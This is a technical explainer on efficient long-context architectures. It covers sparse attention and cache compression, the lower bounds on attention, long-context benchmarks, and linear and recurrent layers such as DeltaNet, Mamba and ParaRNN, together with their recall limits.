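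With a context of one million tokens, the indexers compute about 2.6 million scores for each generated token, instead of the 29 million that separate indexers in all 38 layers would compute. DeepSeek calculates that the FLOPs per generated token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to one million. This calculation counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which lowers the indexers' share of the total. Without that adjustment, the indexers' scores take about 21 billion FLOPs per generated token at one million tokens, compared with 32 billion for the model's 16 billion active weights, so the rise would be well over a quarter.

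The V4.1-Flash base model scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents. Its predecessor, V4-Flash, scored 44.7 with a cache four times as large, and V4-Pro scored 51.5. Differences in model size and training data also affect these scores.

### The global cache and the window cache

The 890 bytes per token cover only the global cache, which spans the full context. Every layer also has a window cache for the last 128 tokens. At about one byte per number, the 40 windows take up roughly 2.6 megabytes, however long the text is. This is negligible beside the global cache's 890 megabytes at one million tokens, but in a conversation of 3,000 tokens the two caches are about the same size.

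For V4, DeepSeek saved the window entries at the end of every prompt and every reply, and these copies filled nearly half of the cache stored between requests. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the copies in ordinary memory for a few minutes and stores the global cache on disk for at least 72 hours. If a user returns after those few minutes, the program reruns the last 128 tokens to rebuild the window.

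An exact rebuild would need another 128 tokens for every layer, since each layer's window depends on the window in the layer below. Rebuilding from fewer tokens is approximate, so the model's later vectors depend slightly on where the stored text ends, but DeepSeek found almost no effect on response quality. Together with the smaller global cache, the change reduces the storage needed between requests to about an eighth.

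### Reading less and storing less

A method can save arithmetic, memory or both. The table compares each change with full attention in every layer, for a long text.

| Change | Cache stored | Cache read per new token | Attention arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key-value heads | less | less | same |
| Latent vectors | less | less | more in decoding |
| Fewer bits per number | less | less | same |
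| Windows in most layers | less | less | less |
| Merging tokens | less | less | less |
| Sharing caches between layers | less | about the same | about the same |
| Sparse selection alone | slightly more | less | less |

*LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) shows how sparse selection can speed up a model without shrinking its cache. The method divides the cache into pages of 16 tokens and keeps a compact summary of the keys in each page. For every new token, it uses the summaries to estimate which pages would receive the most attention, then reads the original keys and values from those pages. The summaries add 4 to 10 per cent to the size of the cache.

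When each head read only 2,048 tokens of a 512,000-token context, a decode step took 10.1 milliseconds instead of 18.0. Since each step needs only a small part of the cache, the full cache can also move to the host computer's larger but slower memory. With the cache there and a context of 256,000 tokens, one chip served 14 conversations instead of three and produced about four times as many tokens in total.

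Selecting tokens also takes compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 attends to 2,048 tokens per query, but its indexer scores every earlier token to choose them. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the indexer needs more FLOPs than the attention it serves once a prompt exceeds about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as many at one million. They work for Subquadratic, a startup that sells a competing method, but the indexer's dimensions support their figures. The ratio overstates the difference in time, because an indexer can use faster, lower-precision number formats.

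Two methods published in October 2026 avoid scoring every entry. One of them, *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026), arranges summaries of the keys in a tree that each query searches from the top. A tree with three levels and 100 branches at each node can hold a million keys. A query that follows the best 16 branches at each level computes 100 + 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,300 scores instead of a million. However, a summary near the top may fail to reflect the one important key beneath it, and the query would then miss that key. Existing models could adopt the method after a billion tokens of further training, and they kept their performance on retrieval, mathematics and coding tasks.

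*Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) groups the keys into clusters and scores the clusters. At 10 million tokens, this made one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, which already used sparse attention, 22.7 times faster in prefill and 4.6 times faster in decoding. Accuracy stayed similar across a range of tasks.

### What the quadratic lower bounds prove

Several theorems rule out computing attention in much less than quadratic time. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved such bounds in 2022 for exact attention and some approximations. Alman and Song gave a sharper result in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023). They consider $n$ queries, keys and values whose dimension grows in proportion to $\log n$ and whose components are no larger than $B$. The algorithm must compute all $n$ outputs with an error that shrinks as a power of $n$.

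If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, some algorithm runs in time almost linear in $n$. Once $B$ reaches a certain constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, no algorithm runs in time $n^{2-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis is the conjecture that no method of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions does substantially better than trying every combination as the conditions get longer.

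The proof encodes a search problem as an attention calculation. The problem is to tell whether any vector in one large set lies close to any vector in another, which is hard to do without comparing most of the pairs. If the vectors have large enough components, a close pair produces a score that dominates the softmax, so accurate attention outputs would reveal it. A fast attention algorithm would therefore solve the search problem quickly enough to contradict the conjecture.

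Learned sparse attention does not contradict this theorem, which applies to algorithms that must closely approximate full softmax attention on every possible input. A sparse layer has to work only on the vectors that a trained model produces from real data, where a few keys often receive most of the weight. If the model is trained with the sparse layer in place, the layer's outputs need not match full attention at all. DeepSeek's methods conflict with the theorem even less, since their indexers still do a quadratic amount of work. The theorem also concerns all $n$ queries together, whereas exact attention for one new token takes only linear time.

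The bounds rule out a fast method that matches full attention on every input. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) extends the argument from computing attention to performing tasks. It shows that, under a similar conjecture, no model that runs in truly subquadratic time can always find the most similar pair among many documents, while a small transformer can. A fast model may still succeed on almost every collection people give it, or use more time by writing out intermediate steps. Testing is the only way to find out how often it fails in practice.

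### Why one planted fact is a weak test

The most common test of a long context is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, often a random code with a label, in a long unrelated text and asks the model to repeat it. The question shares a distinctive string with the hidden sentence, so one key stands out and a sparse method needs to find only that key.

In Hwang's experiments with texts of 32,000 tokens, a model that read only 64 tokens per head at each step found a planted fact every time. It scored 75.2 per cent on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through the text. It failed to find the most frequent words, and so did a version that chose its pages using the exact attention scores. A better indexer would not have helped on that task, because the limit was the amount of text read.

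RULER, a set of 13 tasks from NVIDIA, covers all three abilities and also tests retrieval of several facts at once. MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find particular items among many spread across a long context. Both are more informative than a single-needle test if they are run at the length in question. A longer window does not ensure that a model uses distant evidence reliably, because more text also means more distractions (Tan, Shen and colleagues, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). The best comparison for a sparse method is the same model with full attention at the same length, because a strong base model can hide the damage the method does.

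The time until the first token appears, measured at several context lengths on the same hardware, shows how much the whole model slows as the context grows. Measuring only one attention layer leaves out the feed-forward networks, which take most of the time at short lengths, and counting FLOPs leaves out the memory for the cache. Prices are a less reliable guide. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens while Anthropic charges a fixed rate at any length, and that neither policy necessarily reflects the cost of running the model.

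### Subquadratic's results

Subquadratic launched a model in May 2026 and said its compute grows in proportion to the context length. *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) reports a score of 95.6 per cent on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 94.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MRCR v2, a harder test, a research version scored 83, but the production model scored 65.9, a result verified by a third party. That was below GPT-5.5's 74 but about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.7.

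In June the company released results for SubQ 1.1 Small. To build it, the company replaced the full attention in an existing open-weight model with its own sparse method, then trained the modified model mostly on sequences of a million tokens. Ramirez and colleagues state that every step of the method, including selection, takes linear time, but they do not disclose how it works. Their figures imply that each token reads about 16,000 earlier positions, regardless of context length. They do not publish the cache size per token, so they have demonstrated a saving in arithmetic but not in memory.

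| Test of SubQ 1.1 Small | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 13 tasks | 128,000 tokens | 99.12% |
| One planted fact | 1 and 2 million | 100% |
| One planted fact | 6 and 12 million | 98% |
| Attention FLOPs, one layer | 1 million | 64.5 times fewer than full attention |
| Speed, one layer | 1 million | 56 times FlashAttention-2 |

Finding a fact at 12 million tokens, six times the longest training sequence, is an achievement for the selection method. But each length had only 50 samples, so a score of 98 per cent means one miss, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent. The broader RULER score comes from a length the original model already supported, and most of the remaining errors were in tasks that require collecting information from the whole text. The speed comparison uses a 2023 version of FlashAttention.

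Ramirez and colleagues give no MRCR v2 score, explaining that versions with higher scores on it often did worse in their own checks on code and contracts, and that RULER tracked those checks better. That may be a sound reason to choose a different target in development, but the omitted test is the one on which the verified score had fallen well below the research result. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) names the data company Appen as the independent verifier of its benchmark results. Such a check can confirm the scores, but it can't show that the cost stays linear in a complete model.

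Subquadratic has published better evidence for its newest model, Savant. According to the company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Savant scores 92.6 per cent on RULER at 4 million tokens, its full context length. The first token takes 10.28 seconds to appear at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at 4 million. Four times the text therefore takes 4.4 times as long, whereas computation dominated by full attention would grow about 16-fold. These times cover the whole model, but a service can also shorten a long request by assigning more chips to it. An outside tester could check the claim by fixing the hardware and reporting each of RULER's 13 tasks separately, because the average can stay high even if the model does badly at counting words.

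## Building a recurrent layer that trains in parallel

A recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, so the memory and compute it needs for each new token do not grow with the context. The LSTM's main drawback was that it had to process tokens one at a time during training, because its state update is nonlinear. A layer with a linear update can keep a state and still train in parallel.

Take a state that is a single number. Suppose the first token's update is $h_1=0.5h_0+2$ and the second's is $h_2=0.5h_1+3$. Substituting the first into the second gives $h_2=0.25h_0+4$, a single update of the same form that covers both tokens. A chip can work this out before it knows $h_0$, so it can combine many pairs of updates at the same time. The general rule is

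$$h_2=a_2(a_1h_0+b_1)+b_2=(a_2a_1)\,h_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ at each update, so two updates give $h_2=\sigma(0.5\,\sigma(0.5h_0+2)+3)$. For the usual choices of $\sigma$, this does not simplify to one update of the same form.

### Attention without the softmax

Removing the softmax from attention produces a recurrent layer with a linear update. Without the softmax and the scaling, the output at position $t$ is the sum of the earlier values, each multiplied by its raw score:

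$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(q_tk_i^{\top})\,v_i=q_t\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_i^{\top}v_i$$

The second form takes the query out of the sum, which is possible because the query is the same in every term. The remaining sum does not involve the query at all, so the layer can keep it as a running total:

$$o_t=q_tS_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$$

The vectors here are rows, so $k_t^{\top}v_t$ is the matrix of products of each key component with each value component. (Papers that use column vectors write $k_tv_t^{\top}$.) The state $S_t$ is a matrix of the same shape, however many tokens the layer has processed.

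The two forms agree on a small example. Let the first token have query $(1,1)$, key $(1,0)$ and value $(2,1)$, and the second have query $(2,1)$, key $(1,1)$ and value $(0,3)$.

| | Attention form | Recurrent form |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | score 1; output $1\,(2,1)=(2,1)$ | $S_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$; output $(1,1)\,S_1=(2,1)$ |
| Step 2 | scores 2 and 3; output $2\,(2,1)+3\,(0,3)=(4,11)$ | $S_2=S_1+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$; output $(2,1)\,S_2=(4,11)$ |

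The attention form needs both keys and both values at step 2. The recurrent form needs only $S_1$ and the new token.

The softmax prevents this regrouping because it takes the exponential of each score, and no finite list of features computed separately from the query and the key reproduces that exponential exactly. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced it with a function $\phi$ that makes every component of the queries and keys positive. They also kept a running sum of the transformed keys, so that the weights still add up to one:

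$$o_t=\frac{\phi(q_t)\,S_t}{\phi(q_t)\,z_t^{\top}},\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)^{\top}v_t,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

They reported generation up to 4,000 times as fast as a standard transformer on very long sequences. However, the transformer they describe recomputes attention for all earlier positions at every step, and a KV cache narrows the gap. Later designs mostly drop the division, which *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as a source of numerical instability. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the form without it, $o_t=q_tS_t$, as the starting point for a broad class of current layers.

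Researchers call this layer linear attention because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It predicts less well than softmax attention. Irie and Gershman conclude from the equivalence that, without the softmax, even a cache that grows forever can do no more than a fixed-size matrix. The growing cache justifies its memory use only because the softmax can pick one entry out of many.

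### Three ways to compute the states

In training, a program can choose among several methods that give the same outputs apart from rounding.

One is a masked matrix product, as in ordinary attention:

$$O=(QK^{\top}\odot M)\,V$$

The mask $M$ contains ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. This form computes every position at once without forming a state, but it again requires the $n\times n$ scores, so compute grows quadratically with $n$.

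Another method is the parallel scan, which combines neighbouring updates by the rule for $h_2$ given above. In each round, every position merges its update with one further back, and the distance doubles from round to round. With eight tokens, the update held at each position covers these tokens:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
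| Round 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

After three rounds, every position has an update that covers the whole text up to that point, and applying it to the starting state gives the state at that position. This takes 17 combinations, compared with 7 for a step-by-step calculation. Other versions of the scan avoid most of the repeated work but need about twice as many rounds.

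The scan's drawback is its memory use, because it produces a separate state for every token. For a head with 128 components, each state has 16,384 numbers. The states for 131,072 tokens would take 4.3 gigabytes per head in a 16-bit format, 64 times as much as the head's keys and values. Yang and colleagues explain that the scan is practical when the states are small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory, as they are in Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023.

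Most current layers use the chunked method, which combines the masked product with the recurrence. The program cuts the sequence into chunks of $C$ tokens, usually 64 or 128. Write $Q_c$, $K_c$ and $V_c$ for the queries, keys and values of chunk $c$, and $S_c$ for the state when the chunk begins. Then

$$O_c=Q_cS_c+(Q_cK_c^{\top}\odot M)\,V_c,\qquad S_{c+1}=S_c+K_c^{\top}V_c$$

The first term of the output covers everything before the chunk, and the second covers the tokens inside it. Only the states at the chunk boundaries must be computed in order. Setting $C=1$ gives the step-by-step recurrence, and $C=n$ gives the full masked product. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do fastest.

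The table lists the multiply-adds for one head, excluding those used to compute the queries, keys and values. The example has 131,072 tokens, 128 components per head and chunks of 64 tokens.

| Method | Arithmetic | Sequential steps | Arithmetic in the example | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | $2nd^2$ | $n$ | 4.3 billion | 131,072 |
| Masked product | $2n^2d$ | constant | 4.4 trillion | constant |
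| Scan with little repeated work | about $4nd^2$ | about $2\log_2 n$ | 8.6 billion | 34 |
| Chunked | $2nd(C+d)$ | $n/C$ | 6.4 billion | 2,048 |

Skipping the masked half of the scores would halve the arithmetic for the masked product. The chunked method does 50 per cent more arithmetic than the step-by-step recurrence but takes a sixty-fourth as many steps.

### Decay and gates

Plain linear attention only adds to its state. When the layer reads the state with a query equal to an old key $k_j$, it gets $v_j$ multiplied by the squared length of that key, plus every other value multiplied by the dot product of its key with $k_j$. Those extra terms vanish only if the keys are all perpendicular, and at most 128 keys with 128 components can be. In a text of more than 128 tokens, the stored associations must therefore interfere.

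A simple remedy is to shrink the old state at every step. RetNet (2023) multiplies it by a constant $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, an association loses half its strength in about 69 tokens, whether it matters or not. Later designs compute the decay from the current token, so the layer can keep its state through an aside and clear it when a new topic begins. They differ mainly in how finely they control the decay:

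| Design | Update | What has its own decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$ | the whole state of a head |
| Gated linear attention | $S_t=\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$ | each key component |
| Mamba | $S_t=G_t\odot S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}(\delta_t\odot v_t)$ | each number in the state |

$\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ has the gates $\alpha_t$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies each row of the state by its own gate. In Mamba, the entry of $G_t$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is $e^{-\delta_{t,b}A_{ab}}$, where $A$ is a table of positive numbers fixed after training and $\delta_t$ depends on the token. The layer erases much of the old content and writes the new value strongly when $\delta$ is large, and effectively skips the token, leaving the state almost unchanged, when $\delta$ is near zero.

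The gates don't prevent parallel training because they depend on the layer's input and not on its state, so the program can compute all of them at the start. In the masked product, each 1 in the mask becomes the product of the gates between the two positions it connects, at least when a head has a single gate.

### Replacing an old association

Decay fades all the associations that share a gate, including those the model still needs. The delta rule changes only what the state holds under the current key. It reads the old value, finds the difference from the new one and adds a share $\beta_t$ of that difference. The 2021 layer DeltaNet introduced it to linear attention, with the update

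$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}(v_t-k_tS_{t-1})$$

Suppose the state holds the value $(2,1)$ under the key $(1,0)$, and a later token has the same key and the value $(5,0)$. This could happen in a program that assigns a new value to a variable. Reading with that key then gives:

| Update | Value stored under the key |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | (7, 1) |
| Delta rule, $\beta=0.5$ | (3.5, 0.5) |
| Delta rule, $\beta=1$ | (5, 0) |

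When a new value is stored under an existing key, the delta rule with $\beta=1$ replaces the old value, whereas addition mixes the two. Values stored under perpendicular keys don't change. The rule dates from 1960, when it was introduced to train simple networks. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the stored value and the new one, so the layer takes a small learning step for every token, during use as well as in training.

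The update is still linear in $S_{t-1}$, as regrouping its terms shows:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_t^{\top}k_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}v_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The old state is now multiplied by a full matrix instead of a list of gates, so combining two such updates in a general scan takes about $d^3$ multiplications. The original training program for DeltaNet ran one token at a time, which kept the models small.

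Yang and colleagues found a cheaper route in 2024. The state after any number of delta updates is still a sum of the form $\sum_i k_i^{\top}u_i$, as in plain linear attention, with a corrected value $u_i$ in place of $v_i$:

$$u_t=\beta_t\Big(v_t-\sum_{i<t}(k_tk_i^{\top})\,u_i\Big)$$

Each corrected value depends on the ones before it, but within a chunk of 64 tokens these dependencies form a system of 64 equations whose coefficients come from the keys and the $\beta$s. The program can prepare these systems for all chunks at once, before it computes any state, and then continue almost as in ordinary chunked linear attention. Solving one system for the whole sequence would take far too much computation, because the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the length.

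With this method, Yang and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.87, compared with 17.06 for Mamba, 17.22 for gated linear attention and 16.85 for a transformer. On one H100, it trained about as fast as gated linear attention and much faster than Mamba.

### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

The delta rule cannot clear the state quickly, because each token changes only what lies along its own key. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds one decay gate per head:

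$$S_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_t^{\top}k_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}v_t$$

Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*, gives every key component its own gate:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_t^{\top}k_t)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_t^{\top}v_t$$

Read from right to left, the update first decays the old state, then removes a share $\beta_t$ of what remains under the current key and writes the same share of the new value. One key component might hold facts about the whole document with a gate near 1, while another loses its contents within a sentence. If all the gates in a head are equal, the update matches Gated DeltaNet's. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that a single number, $\beta_t$, still sets the replacement strength for the whole head. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own chunked algorithm for this update, which needs much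 less computation than a method for general matrices of this type. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 use it, according to Kimi (2026).

The gates in both designs lie between 0 and 1. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lets them go down to −1 and lets $\beta$ rise to 2. A gate of −1 flips the sign of one component, and a delta update with $\beta=2$ reflects the state in the direction of the key. Together, these two reflections make a rotation, which neither standard design can produce in one update. Training ran at 96 to 97 per cent of its original speed. The change made little difference to language modelling but helped on tasks that require tracking a sequence of changes.

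### Why the LSTM does not fit

The gates and the candidate $\tilde m_t$ in the LSTM's cell update, $m_t=F_t\odot m_{t-1}+I_t\odot\tilde m_t$, depend on $h_{t-1}$. The program can't compute them until it has finished the previous step, so it can't combine steps in parallel, even though the update has the form of a gated linear recurrence.

If the gates and the candidate depend only on the input, the same equation becomes a linear recurrence. Irie and Gershman describe Mamba as a "cell-only LSTM" for this reason, and list earlier layers that use the same idea, including Quasi-RNNs (2017) and the Simple Recurrent Unit (2018). But a layer's gates can then no longer depend on its own state. Stacking layers partly compensates, since the gates in an upper layer can depend on the states of the layers below, but a fixed number of layers still cannot perform some step-by-step computations.

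### Solving a nonlinear recurrence by iteration

A program can also keep the nonlinear update and guess all the states at once. Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, treat the $n$ updates of a recurrent network as $n$ equations in $n$ unknown states and solve them with Newton's method:

1. The program guesses every state by applying the update to each token as if the previous state were zero.
2. It replaces the nonlinear update at each position with a straight-line approximation around the current guess.
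3. The result is a linear recurrence for the corrections, which the program solves with a parallel scan.
4. It adds the corrections to the guesses and repeats from step 2.

Take the update $h_t=\tanh(0.5h_{t-1}+1)$, starting from zero:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.7616 | 0.7616 | 0.7616 |
| After one iteration | 0.7616 | 0.8811 | 0.8945 |
| Computed in order | 0.7616 | 0.8811 | 0.8938 |

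A second iteration makes all three values exact. For $n$ tokens, the method is guaranteed to finish within $n$ iterations, but this guarantee is useless in practice because computing the states in order would take less computation. The method is worthwhile only if a few iterations are enough. In ParaRNN, Danieli and colleagues found that three were enough for both networks they tested, before and after training, and that longer sequences hardly changed this. Other recurrent networks may need more.

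The fastest version ran up to 665 times as fast as the same network applied one token at a time. The researchers then trained models with up to 7 billion weights, using an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler gated network with a single state. Each model got about 20 training tokens per weight, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the perplexities:

| Model size | Transformer | GRU | LSTM | Mamba-2 |
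|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The two nonlinear networks trail the transformer at smaller sizes and pass it at 2.9 billion weights, but Mamba-2, which has a linear update, is ahead at every size. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the GRU and 715 for the LSTM. Such short sequences favour the transformer in speed, and they are a weak test of how well a recurrent state handles long texts.

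These networks also differ from the classic ones, which have full weight matrices between successive states. With full matrices, the scan would have to store a $d\times d$ matrix for every token and multiply these matrices together. Danieli and colleagues made the matrices diagonal, so each component of the new state depends only on the same component of the old one, and only the feed-forward layers mix components. The results show that a nonlinear update can train in parallel at scale when its structure is this simple, but not that the original 1997 LSTM can.

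### State size and cache size

A matrix-shaped state is much larger than the LSTM's state vectors but needs no extra weights, because the layer updates its $d\times d$ matrix for each token using one key and one value of $d$ numbers each.

In a model shaped like Llama 65B, with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 components, each head would have a state of 128 by 128 numbers. The whole state would take up 168 megabytes in a 16-bit format, 64 times as much as that of the LSTM with the same depth and width. This size is typical of the recurrent models that Yang and colleagues compare, whose states range from half to four times as large relative to the model's depth and width.

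| Tokens in the context | Recurrent state | KV cache, 64 key-value heads | KV cache, 8 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 MB | 2.6 GB (16 times the state) | 328 MB (2 times) |
| 100,000 | 168 MB | 262 GB (1,560 times) | 33 GB (195 times) |
| 1,000,000 | 168 MB | 2.6 TB (15,600 times) | 328 GB (1,950 times) |

The recurrent state is as large as the full cache at 64 tokens and the cache with eight key-value heads at 512, so it saves little or no memory for a short prompt. Its advantage at long contexts also depends on the cache it is compared with. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 89 megabytes of global cache for 100,000 tokens, which is about half the size of the recurrent state in the table, and 890 megabytes for a million tokens, which is about five times its size. However, DeepSeek's model has only half as many layers. A compressed cache of this kind still keeps separate entries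 for different parts of the text, whereas Tan and colleagues note that individual past tokens can no longer be retrieved directly from a recurrent state.

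## Testing recall and step-by-step tracking

Researchers use two kinds of test to compare a fixed-size recurrent state with a growing KV cache. In a recall test, the model must reproduce an exact detail from earlier in the text, such as a phone number. In a tracking test, it reads a series of changes, such as the moves in a chess game, and must give the final state. Attention is strong on recall and weak on tracking, while classic recurrent networks are strong on tracking and weak on recall. Many of the linear recurrences that train in parallel have trouble with both.

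### How much a fixed state can copy

The simplest recall test is copying. A model reads a random string followed by a marker, then has to reproduce the string. If the model always picks the most probable token, everything it writes after the marker depends only on its state at that point. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so it can lead to at most $2^b$ different outputs. For example, a two-bit state allows at most four outputs, but there are eight strings of three binary digits, so the model must get at least four wrong.

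For strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, this gives

$$\text{share of strings copied correctly}\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a fixed-size state limits how many strings a model can copy, whatever its update rule and however many weights it has. Each missing bit halves the largest share of strings the model can copy, so a model whose state is ten bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024.

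A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers in 16-bit format can therefore store at most about 4,200 random tokens, and the 168-megabyte state of a recurrent model shaped like Llama 65B can store at most 86 million. Because of this limit, neither state can hold unlimited text perfectly, but the limit doesn't explain why a model fails on a few hundred tokens.

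A transformer avoids the bound because its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. After writing "The keys", it finds where those two tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them, "were". The method can fail if the same short run of tokens occurs twice. Matching longer runs makes this unlikely in random strings.

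### Copying and phone-book experiments

A proof that a model can represent a solution does not show that training will find it. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they could get to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

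In a second experiment, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, and the researchers then tested them on longer strings. Accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as strings passed 50 letters for Mamba and the LSTM, but declined gradually for the transformers. A transformer with the position encoding used in the proof stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

The pattern also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave published models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both came from families trained on the same text collection. The Mamba models predicted that text slightly better than transformers of the same size, so a model can have a good average loss and still have poor recall.

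Prompt order also affects recall. When the search key came before the string, Mamba and the LSTM found the answer even in strings longer than those in training. They only had to keep the key and whatever followed the match. When the key came last, any part of the string might be needed, and both models did poorly beyond the training length. A recurrent model therefore has to store less when a question comes before a long document than when it comes after.

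### Associative recall in ordinary text

Ordinary text also requires recall. If an article has introduced Tim Rice, the next "Tim" will probably be followed by "Rice". In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and measured such cases separately. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that was rare in the training data but had already occurred in the same text. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average performance gap between attention and the alternatives.

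Most of the competitors were gated convolutions, which combine very long convolutions with gates. RWKV fits the same mathematical description, though researchers usually call it a recurrent network. The table gives perplexities for models with about 350 to 360 million weights:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
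| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on everything except recall. Greater size did not make up for weaker recall. On recall tokens, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights had a perplexity of 3.43, compared with 2.41 for an attention model with 70 million.

Earlier artificial tests had not revealed this gap because each text had only one question and the vocabulary was small. Arora and colleagues designed a test with many questions per text. After reading "A 4 B 3 C 6", for example, the model has to answer 4 for A, 6 for C and 3 for B. Two-layer attention models with vectors of 64 components solved it at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions needed vectors with roughly as many components as the text had tokens.

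Another experiment supports the view that recall causes the gap. The researchers added attention to three layers of a convolutional model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed 85 per cent of the gap on recall tokens, while attention at randomly chosen tokens closed none of it.

### What newer recurrent layers can recall

These convolutions use the same filters for every text, whereas newer recurrent layers compute from each token what to store and erase. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) applied the test with many questions to such layers. A layer could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, and the number of weights had little effect.

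They then trained single layers with the state size used in their language models, on texts of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention 3,018. Both results are far from the counting bound because the stored pairs interfere with each other long before the state runs out of bits. In a vocabulary of 4,096 keys and 4,096 values, a pair carries at most 24 bits, while 32 numbers in 16-bit format hold 512 bits.

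Ordinary language training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million weights on web text, then had them predict the second copy of a repeated passage. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4 per cent of the tokens correctly and the DeltaNet model 56 per cent. With 4,096 tokens, the DeltaNet model's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent it reached without seeing the first copy.

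Further training on copying raised that figure to 99.8 per cent, but the model's accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers got better results with a gentler method. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. Four kinds of recurrent model then matched a normally trained transformer on distant recall tokens, but their average perplexity on two language tests rose by 2.0. The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent models, because recall-focused training also improves transformers.

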